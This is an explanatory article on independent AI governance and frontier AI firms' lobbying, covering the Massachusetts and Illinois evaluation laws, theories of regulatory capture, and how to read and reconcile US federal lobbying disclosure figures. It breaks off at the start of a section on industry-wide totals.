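# Independent AI governance and the influence of lobbying by large AI firms

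## What independent AI governance means and who has a stake in the rules

AI governance is the set of laws, enforcement authorities, outside inspections and internal company rules that a society uses to control how companies build and release artificial intelligence. It is independent to the extent that the people who make the judgements neither answer to those companies nor profit with them. Independence matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold much of the technical knowledge that regulators need, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from what regulators decide.

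AI companies and state officials both have a stake in a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of AI models. The state Senate passed the economic development bill in July 2026, with a clause requiring large frontier developers to hire outside evaluators at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion or more in property damage. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic supports the clause and that OpenAI opposes it, arguing that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the same dangers. Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*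 (2026). Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies to the state, must also agree to the clause. In early December the two chambers were still negotiating. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the House version has no AI provisions and that the bill dies if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

### Three levels of governance

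Public law is the level most people think of. Legislatures write the rules, and regulators, attorneys general and courts apply them. In Illinois, where the governor signed a comparable law in July 2026, only the state attorney general may enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Work at this level continues long after the vote, so a company that failed to get the text it wanted can still try to influence how the law is implemented. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law, SB 53, as consequential well beyond the state.

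Outside evaluators form another level. In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government examines the developer's models or practices. It can check whether the company has kept its own published promises, or test how dangerous a model is regardless of those promises. The Illinois law requires the compliance check once a year, starting in 2028, and the Massachusetts clause would add the danger test every few months. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to dismantling the engine and rebuilding it.

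That difference partly explains OpenAI's record, which otherwise looks inconsistent. The company supported the Illinois bill, and in September 2026 it endorsed an audit mandate in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. When a company "supports audits," readers still need to know which job the auditor would do, how often, and under whose law.

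The developer's board of directors is the level of oversight closest to the decisions. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and can in principle hold back a model that worries them, but they owe duties to the company and often own part of it. The levels also depend on one another. Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that contains the evaluation clause, an annual auditor would report on the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has named senior staff to carry out its safety commitments and given them the power to do so. If managers showed the auditor only favorable information, the attorney general, who reads the audit, would be no better informed than the auditor.

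### Four kinds of independence

A body can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. The Massachusetts amendment, for example, deals with funding, appointment, information and decisions separately, and goes further toward independence in some of these than in others.

Funding is independent when overseers' income does not depend on pleasing the company they oversee. The amendment bars evaluators from any "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer. It also lets the developer pay them at market rates when no other funding exists, provided the payment does not vary with the findings. An evaluator could meet that condition on every contract and still have a reason to please the developer in order to win the next one. The amendment seems intended to address this problem by also directing the attorney general to provide public money or arrange pooled funding,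 if the legislature appropriates it. The same test applies to regulators, whose budgets may come from taxpayers or from fees on the industry, and to boards, whose directors may hold shares that gain value from faster releases.

Appointment concerns who chooses the overseers and who can remove them. In Massachusetts, the developer would choose its own evaluator. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and look into a licensing system, which would narrow the developer's choice. Presidents, governors or ministers usually appoint regulators, and whoever controls the votes chooses directors.

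Informational independence is the hardest kind to secure, because the developer starts with nearly all the information. The amendment would entitle evaluators to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. But the developer could require them to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These limits help prevent leaks that could aid thieves or attackers, but they also make it harder for anyone else to check the evaluator's reasoning. A board has a milder version of this problem when its members know only what management tells them.

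A decision is independent if no interested party can dictate it beforehand or quietly undo it afterwards. Massachusetts evaluators would reach their own conclusions and publish their own reports, with limited redactions. But the state could not use the findings to halt AI development, so a developer could continue despite an alarming report. Congress can also limit state regulators by passing a law that displaces state law, which is called preemption. Stricter state laws survive "floor" preemption but not "ceiling" preemption.

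### Lobbying, conflicts of interest and capture

Lobbying is a direct attempt to influence legislators or officials on behalf of an interest, whether or not the law requires disclosure. It is legal, and officials often learn something from it. Disclosure rules cover only part of the wider business of influencing policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes an AI defence company, TurbineOne, that gets messaging advice from a lobbying firm. The lobbying firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees do not appear in any public filing.

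A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes decisions on the public's behalf could personally gain or lose from them. An official who hopes to work for an AI developer, for example, has a conflict of interest even if all their decisions are sound.

Regulatory capture means that industry influence has turned regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials regard as a problem. Thirteen named advocacy, and nine named information management. These counts show which channels the experts have noticed or fear, not how well each one works.

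Those experts worried mainly about capture that leaves rules weak, lopsided or missing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warn of the opposite problem, in which strict safety rules keep rivals' models off the market and so protect the companies that already lead it. Since capture can make rules either weaker or stricter, a law's strictness is poor evidence of who shaped it.

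### Who wants what from the rules

Frontier developers want rules they can predict and afford, and they lobby on issues that affect their business. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports from federal filings that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Firms can also shape a bill by supporting it. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois lawmakers amended the audit clause in their bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others, clarifying auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information.

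Chip and cloud firms earn money whenever anyone trains or runs a model, so they gain from more customers, fewer export limits and quick approval of data centres. Venture investors own stakes in many young companies, and a separate rulebook in each state would raise costs for all of those companies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, has published a constitutional argument that some state AI proposals unduly burden interstate commerce. Its founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also finance Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the consistent goal of such groups is a single national framework that overrides state rules.

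Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without doing so under their own names. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress fought the Illinois audit requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz were members of Chamber of Progress in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Another association, TechNet, complained that without national standards auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", Capitol News Illinois reports. The complaint has some merit, since two competent auditors with no common standard could reach different conclusions. The Illinois requirement survived, but a similar one in New York's RAISE Act was dropped after months of negotiation in which, the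 NYU centre writes, industry had heavy influence.

Copyright holders want AI companies to get permission and pay for the music, books and journalism they train on. They are also a serious lobby. In 2025 the songwriters' society ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did, by Bloomberg Government's count. Their interests, like the developers', sometimes but not always match the public's.

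Governments regulate AI companies while also buying from them and promoting their growth. Anthropic lobbied over Pentagon procurement and an Energy Department research programme in mid-2026, around the time the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline. The Trump administration has also backed a $500 billion infrastructure project for data centres, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal government as having actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A government that is counting on AI for economic growth has its own reason to regulate the industry lightly, even if no company asks it to.

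Advocacy groups generally claim to speak for the public, but they have funders too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tracks how companies act towards regulation in its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which is a useful source but comes from a group with a stake in the rules. Everything-PR's *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation, and What They Actually Want* (2026) lists Anthropic, itself an AI developer, among the funders of the side seeking stricter rules, and places Brockman on the side of federal preemption.

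### Where the firms disagree

AI companies have conflicting interests in regulation. Export controls, which limit the countries and companies that may buy advanced AI chips, divide sellers of chips and cloud services from some developers. Fortune (2025) compared what companies told the new Trump administration about the "diffusion rule", a since-withdrawn Biden-era measure that sorted countries into tiers with different import limits.

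AI companies are also divided over open weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone download and run it. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*, and Anthropic opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

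| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Other firms | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main interest | Sells access to closed models | Sells access to closed models | Sells closed models and cloud services | Nvidia sells chips; Microsoft sells cloud services | James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*; Fortune |
| State AI laws | Wants stricter ones while no federal standard exists | Sought to block state rules in 2025; backed Illinois's law in 2026; opposes the Massachusetts clause | Sought to block state rules in 2025; objects to the Massachusetts clause | Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047 in 2024 | Ryan; Bloomberg Government; Capitol News Illinois; Shopifreaks; Future of Life Institute |
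| Export controls (March 2025) | Wanted tighter limits, extended to Nvidia's H20 chip | Suggested a global ban on Huawei's chips | Opposed the diffusion rule as a burden on US cloud providers | Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to get around earlier controls | Fortune |
| Open weights (July 2026) | Warns that developers cannot recall released weights; opposes blanket bans | Signed the letter late | Not among the first signatories | Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed at the outset | Axios; SiliconANGLE; TechRadar; Constantin |

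Commercial interest predicts many of these positions, but not all. Chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds signed the open-weights letter, and all of them can profit from models they do not own. Anthropic, however, competes with open models and still opposes a blanket ban on them. It also supports evaluations in Massachusetts that would require its time and money. One reading is that the company believes its own warnings about risk. Another, in line with Sacks's charge, is that a rich developer can afford costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. The positions alone do not show which reading is right. They also change, as OpenAI's view of the letter did after its publication, so a stated position is of little use without a date.

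### What to ask of any arrangement

Four questions apply equally to a statute, an audit contract and a company charter:

- Who pays the people who judge, and who decides whether the money continues?
- Who appoints them, and who can dismiss them?
- Who holds the information, and can the judges get it without the company's consent?
- Who can overrule the judgement, or ignore it at no cost?

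## The case for keeping interested firms at a distance, and the case against

Insulation means rules on money, appointments, contacts and information that keep interested parties from steering a decision. It has costs as well as benefits, so it needs a justification. Five premises capture most of the argument for it:

1. Developers gain from releasing models quickly, while other people bear much of the harm if a model proves dangerous.
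2. A few firms with large stakes organise more easily than a large public with small ones.
3. Regulators depend on those firms for technical knowledge.
4. Society could not undo some of the errors that a biased regulator might make.
5. Insulation prevents more errors than it causes.

If all five are true, governments should limit how far developers can influence the bodies that oversee them. The argument fails without the claim that insulation prevents more errors than it causes. That claim is easy to overlook, and most of the objections concern it.

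### Who gains from speed

A developer that releases a better model before its rivals wins customers and investment. If criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn that competition might lead developers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. They add that a market with few producers could have the opposite effect, because a company without close rivals has less reason to hurry and would bear more of the consequences of its own mistakes. The pressure to hurry seems more relevant today, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all competing at the frontier.

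Courts can make developers pay damages for some of the harm they cause. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general law, including the law on fraud and consumer protection, can already deal with most of what AI will bring. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. A firm with $50 billion in assets loses no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the additional $450 billion of damage. Developers do lose money and customers from ordinary failures, so their interests are closer to the public's on those failures and diverge most over the largest harms.

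### Three firms and 300 million people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small stakes. Suppose a safety rule would cost three AI firms $100 million each and would be worth $2 to each of 300 million people. The rule would cost $300 million and bring $600 million in benefits, for a net gain to society of $300 million.

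Suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and a $20 million campaign on the other side would restore them.

| | Three firms | 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the rule | $100 million each, $300 million in all | $2 each, $600 million in all |
| Value of ten percentage points | $10 million each, $30 million in all | 20 cents each, $60 million in all |
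| Equal share of a $20 million campaign | $6.7 million each | 7 cents each |

No firm would pay for the whole campaign, since it would spend $20 million to gain $10 million. But three firms can meet, split the cost and each come out about $3.3 million ahead. The public has twice as much at stake as the three firms combined and could defend the rule for about seven cents per person. Yet it is hard to collect seven cents from 300 million people, and those who refuse to pay get the same protection as those who contribute. Reading about the bill is hardly worth the effort for a gain of 20 cents. Even if one person in a thousand gave $10 to an advocacy group, the group would raise only $3 million of the $20 million needed.

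In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Firms offer campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party members. In return, they seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or controls that keep prices high. Stigler concluded that industries, "as a rule", acquire regulation and benefit most from it.

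The same logic can produce a rule that costs more than it is worth. The Independent Institute's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* gives the example of the US requirement to blend corn-based fuel into petrol, which greatly benefits corn farmers and processors and costs each of many consumers a little. In both cases, the better-organised group can be expected to win.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, find that Stigler offered thin evidence for his theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. He showed that American states with shorter railway hauls set stricter weight limits on trucks, and inferred that railways had obtained the limits to hold back competitors. But sparsely populated states tend to have longer hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature concerned only with safety might have set the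 same limits. Within a few years of Stigler's article, Congress deregulated airlines and trucking, removing barriers of the kind he thought industries wanted. Around the same time, environmental and consumer movements won extensive new rules that businesses had opposed.

Part of the explanation is that industries have organised opponents too. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman showed in 1976 that an official who wants political support will usually compromise between groups instead of giving one of them everything. In the example above, a fourth company that expected to earn $50 million from selling safety audits would gain $5 million from a ten-percentage-point improvement in the rule's chances, and might spend up to that much to defend it. The public would then have an ally, though one that cares about selling audits and not necessarily about safety. The public is probably at less of a disadvantage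 on issues that divide the AI firms, such as open weights, than on issues where they agree.

### What regulators cannot find out alone

Firms have a further advantage if officials must ask them for the facts. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature relies on the agency to learn something that only the firm knows, such as how cheaply it could meet a stricter standard. The firm profits if the agency withholds the answer from the legislature, so it has a reason to offer officials something in exchange, such as a later job. A firm may also change the decision without offering anything, by choosing which true facts to pass on.

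Dickinson identifies two gaps in what governments know about AI. Agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists, and even expert staff do not see how companies adjust systems already in use or weigh one risk against another. When firms fill these gaps, they can present their internal practices as "best practices", which suits them and may be expensive for competitors that work differently. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use safety rules to enrich themselves.

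Metcalf's warning is awkward for people who see insulation mainly as a way to get stricter rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expresses a similar worry with the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". In the story, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors. Sincere safety advocates could likewise help a large developer burden its rivals. Insulation should apply equally to developers that ask for regulation and those that resist it.

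Regulators depend more on firms when policymaking is complex. The political scientist Nolan McCarty concluded from a formal model in *New Working Paper* (2011) that policy in such areas tends to favour the regulated industry. But Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the same model implies relying on the industry can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Regulators' dependence on firms is perhaps the best supported of the five premises, and it is also the main reason to doubt that complete separation would work.

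### Influence without payment

Officials can favour an industry without wanting anything from it. The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for when regulators come to share an industry's outlook and believe that what helps the industry helps the public.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, Citibank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this left Citibank subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because the state regulated lightly. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

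Kwak does not allege bribery. A reasonable official could have believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits would make credit cheaper, much as an official today might believe that a single national rulebook would help AI companies serve everyone better. But that alone does not explain why banking agencies, over two decades, so often settled on the view that suited the banks.

According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, part of Kwak's answer is that regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as members of their own group and from people of high status. Both effects could occur in AI, where developers employ some of the field's most admired researchers. Seven of the 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named cultural capture through status as a way for the industry to gain influence.

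Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that it is difficult to distinguish from plain ideology. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), who regard the capture of AI regulation as an emergency, report that "regulation stifles innovation" is among the narratives people most often use to justify it. But an official may believe that regulation slows innovation because it sometimes does, so treating the belief itself as a sign of capture assumes what needs to be proved. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* warns that people can misuse accusations of capture, and recommends equal scepticism towards firms that favour regulation and firms that oppose it.

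A ban on gifts or on later jobs in the industry would do little about this. Wider contact might do more. Kwak suggests that agencies consult a range of independent experts and assign some staff to argue the other side.

### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Governments correct many bad rules after seeing their effects, but they could not undo a company's release of a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a slower route to disaster, in which harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power worsen one another until they cause or amount to a catastrophe. If AI firms gained enough power in this way, a later legislature might be too weak to reverse the decisions that allowed it.

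Delay can do permanent harm too. If the Massachusetts evaluations held back a model that defends against cyberattacks, as OpenAI fears, a hospital might never recover the records it lost in the meantime. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a reason to take great care over any decision, either to release a model or to delay it. It favours insulating the decision from firms only where their influence pushes towards the larger or less reversible mistake. That seems likely for the release of a model that could help to kill many people, but is much less clear for a rule on labelling AI-generated images.

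### Do regulators need the firms?

Regulators who avoid an industry may write bad rules for it. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and would rather work out when a close relationship is a problem than engage in "name calling".

Poorly designed safety rules can reduce safety. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) modelled one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law requires a minimum safety investment from the company that adapts the model, the developer may invest less and rely on the other company to make up the difference, which can lower overall safety. In their analysis, better-designed requirements improved safety, and some left both companies better off.

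All three authors work at universities, which weakens the objection that only the firms know enough to prevent such mistakes. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models. A nurse, for example, may be the first to notice that a hospital's AI system gives bad advice. But the nurse cannot inspect the training data or test a model that the developer has not released, so outside expertise can replace only some of what the firms know.

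California's 2018 privacy law shows both the benefits and drawbacks of industry advice. Dickinson recounts how legislators hurried to pass the law before voters could approve a stricter ballot measure, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The advice helped them avoid a disastrously restrictive law, but it also led to vague definitions and exceptions that favoured the industry, and to compliance costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. The law still gave users meaningful new rights.

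Simpler rules would reduce regulators' need for advice from industry. In an essay on financial regulation, Calabria puts simplicity first among the ways to limit capture, because special interests have the most influence when regulators need the industry's help to understand an issue. In AI, though, a simple rule can go out of date quickly. A legal threshold for model size is easy to check, but it may soon cover ordinary models and miss dangerous ones that companies build differently.

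### The right to petition

Firms also have a right to be heard. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right of companies, as well as individuals, to petition the government. In 1961, in a conflict that Stigler would later study, the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would restrict trucks, even if they meant to damage a competitor. People who must obey a rule also have a reasonable moral claim to comment on it first.

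The constitutional right to petition the government is limited. In 1954 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made lobbyists register and disclose their finances. In 1984, in a case about Minnesota's community colleges, it held that the Constitution does not oblige policymakers to listen. A government can therefore publish its contacts with AI developers, decline private meetings with them and refuse them seats on an advisory panel. A ban on sending comments to a regulator would be much harder to defend, but a government can keep firms at a distance without one.

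### Officials have interests of their own

Public-choice theory assumes that officials pursue their own interests, as economists usually assume buyers and sellers do. William Niskanen, a leading public-choice theorist, argued that bureaucrats care about salary, reputation and power, among other things. If so, a regulator free of industry influence may still put its own interests before the public's.

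Dickinson's example is the US Food and Drug Administration. If the agency approves a drug that later harms people, newspapers and politicians blame it. If it delays a good drug, patients may die, but few people will know which patients the drug would have saved. Officials therefore have a personal reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator could face the same incentive. Keeping developers away would not correct it and might make it worse, because developers are among the few who will complain loudly about an unnecessary delay.

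Some critics conclude that governments should regulate less, or differently. Dickinson prefers to let courts adapt existing law, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that competing private bodies certify developers under government oversight. But Kidd (2022) finds that although an industry regulating itself is less hampered by a lack of knowledge than a government is, it may be more subject to the self-interested pressures that public-choice theory describes. Courts, meanwhile, usually act after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

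A rule can also be worth keeping despite some capture. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful interests distort regulation but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Moss and Carpenter compare a rule's benefits with its costs, including the cost of capture. The safety rule in the example above brings $600 million in benefits and costs $300 million. If lobbying removed $200 million of the benefits without changing the cost, society would still be $100 million better off with the rule. If lobbying removed $400 million, repeal would be better. Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture rarely makes repeal the better choice, although Dal Bó wrote in 2006 that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce.

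Public-choice theory also offers some support for insulating regulators' budgets and careers from the firms they regulate, because if officials respond to incentives, it matters who provides them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Kwak, the US Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to attract fee-paying banks by promising to supervise them loosely. Stigler himself wrote that a different kind of regulator would require different political support and a way to reward commissioners "unrelated to their services" to the industry.

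### Experts who answer to nobody

Protections that insulate an AI governance body from firms could also insulate it from the public. A panel of scientists with secure funding and long terms might impose its own tolerance for risk on people who do not share it, and voters would have no easy way to remove its members.

The regulator in the Citibank case shows how little public opposition can achieve. In 2003 it proposed further rules to displace state banking laws and received more than 2,700 comments. Most of the individually written ones opposed the plan, but the agency kept the central provision after making some changes. Its officials were much more independent of the public than of the banks' outlook.

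Anyone proposing to insulate an AI regulator therefore has to specify whom to insulate it from. A regulator can refuse money and private meetings from developers while still answering to courts, legislators and the press. Moss and Carpenter count judicial review, press scrutiny and public comment among the existing American defences against capture, so accountability to the public and independence from industry can support each other. The two conflict when firms exert their influence through elected politicians. A legislature that can cut a regulator's budget can do so on an industry's behalf, and any protection against that also weakens democratic control over the regulator.

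### Hearing firms without letting them decide

The disagreement is much smaller if regulators can be insulated from AI firms' influence and still consult them. Few critics of insulation want developers to choose their own regulators, and its advocates rarely want regulators to know nothing about the industry. Dickinson, for example, warns of capture but also says that governments should not shun industry input. Governments that have joined the international tobacco-control treaty go further and protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. But they do not need cigarette makers to explain how smoking causes disease, whereas AI regulators need developers to explain their models.

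In the example of the three firms, officials cannot judge the rule without knowing what it would cost, and the firms know this best. The rule would actually cost each firm $100 million. If each claimed $250 million, the total would appear to be $750 million, more than the $600 million the rule is worth to the public, and honest officials might drop it. If officials refused to hear from the firms, they would have to guess the cost, and could just as easily adopt a rule that cost too much.

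Under a better procedure, each firm would submit its estimate in writing, with supporting records, and rivals and independent engineers could challenge the figure in public. The firms would have no part in choosing or paying the officials, or in voting on the result. Firms could still exaggerate, but their challengers could use the records to expose it.

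## Counting the money AI firms spend on lobbying and elections

Companies that lobby the US federal government must file quarterly reports of their lobbying spending. These reports are the best public record of how much AI firms pay to influence policy, but they cover only part of the effort, and totals compiled from them often differ by millions of dollars. Election spending involves much larger sums and is reported under a separate system that gives donors more ways to stay hidden.

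### How to read a lobbying report

A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Both file quarterly reports, due 20 days after the quarter ends. Each report lists the lobbyists, the issues they worked on, the parts of government they contacted, and a single figure for the money.

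A person counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Guidance on this rule gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% of his but contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client. Under the same rule, a chief executive who argues for weaker export controls at two White House dinners will probably not appear on the company's list of lobbyists.

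Whether a conversation counts as lobbying also depends on whom the company talks to. The president, members of Congress, their staff, agency heads and many political appointees are covered officials, but most career civil servants are not. A developer could spend weeks discussing a draft testing standard with an agency's technical staff without making a "lobbying contact". Technical discussions required by a government contract, such as a developer's contract with the Pentagon, are exempt too.

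A company's reported lobbying total should include the pay and overhead of employees who lobby, fees to outside lobbyists, and the part of its trade-association dues that pays for lobbying, according to slides by the law firm Skadden. The total usually leaves out state lobbying, advertising aimed at the public, and grants to think tanks. But companies can instead report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. Companies that do so cannot subtract those costs, so two companies that did the same work could report different totals.

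The reports also do not divide the money by issue. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta lobbied on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other things, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of its $5.99 million went on AI. Defence companies' spending on AI lobbying is also hard to separate out. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* describes how Honeywell's 2025 lobbying tied AI funding to wider defence budgets instead of treating it separately.

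### What the companies reported in 2026

The table shows each company's reported federal lobbying spending on all issues in the first half of the year. The first-quarter figures come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
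|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.4 million (calculated from The Next Web's growth rate) | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.20 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, still the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the second quarter it spent almost twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Spending by those two is growing much faster, though from a low starting point. Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024 and spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. By the middle of 2026 it had already spent more that year than in all of 2025.

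Growth rates from a single quarter can be misleading. Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled from $620,000 to $1.9 million between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), but had dropped to $1.25 million by the second quarter of 2026, so the trend can look like a rise or a fall depending on which quarters are compared.

### Why one count is about $1.7 million higher

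*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter total $4.42 million ($1.20 million + $1.97 million + $1.25 million), which leaves about $1.7 million unexplained.

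The most likely explanation is that POGO counted payments to outside lobbying firms twice. If a developer spends $1 million on its own lobbyists and $500,000 on outside firms, it must report the full $1.5 million. The outside firms must also report the $500,000 as income from that client. Anyone who searches the public database for the developer's name and adds up every report will get $2 million.

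An Albanian news report, 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), puts third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at just under $6 million, based on the companies' official filings.

| Combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own reports | $4.4 million | just under $6 million | about a third |
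| POGO's count | about $6.1 million (implied) | about $7.5 million | 23% |
| Difference | about $1.7 million | a little over $1.5 million | |

The difference is similar in both quarters, as it would be if the companies paid outside firms steady monthly fees and POGO counted those fees twice. Double counting would also explain why POGO found slower growth, since adding the same amount to both quarters lowers the percentage increase.

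POGO's comparison with the previous year supports the same conclusion. POGO found that spending had risen 61% since the third quarter of 2025, which implies a total of about $4.7 million for that quarter. Nvidia reported $1.9 million for the quarter and Anthropic reported $1 million. OpenAI must have reported less than $1.2 million, because Axios described that amount as a record for OpenAI when the company reached it in 2026. The three companies' own reports therefore came to less than $4.1 million, at least half a million dollars below POGO's implied total.

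Other explanations fit less well. OpenAI has filed through more than one legal entity, and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) distinguishes OpenAI's for-profit company from its nonprofit arm. But a second entity would have had to spend more than OpenAI's main one to fill the gap. Late corrections might explain one odd quarter, but probably not three. Double counting is still an inference from the arithmetic, which POGO could confirm or refute by publishing the list of reports it added together. Until then, just under $6 million is the better estimate for the third quarter.

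Double counting may not explain every inflated figure. Meikuio's *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026) found that Nvidia itself reported $4.97 million in lobbying spending for 2025. CBS had published a larger total, and the paper could not trace $3.7 million of it.

A count of a company's lobbying spending should start with the company's own report and leave out those filed by its outside firms. If the company employs no lobbyists and files no report, the count should add up the outside firms' reports instead. Subsidiaries that employ their own lobbyists file their own reports, which need to be checked separately. Separate filing may be why the watchdog group Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, in the second quarter, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google.

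### Three ways to add up an industry

Published totals for the whole industry differ mainly because they measure different things.

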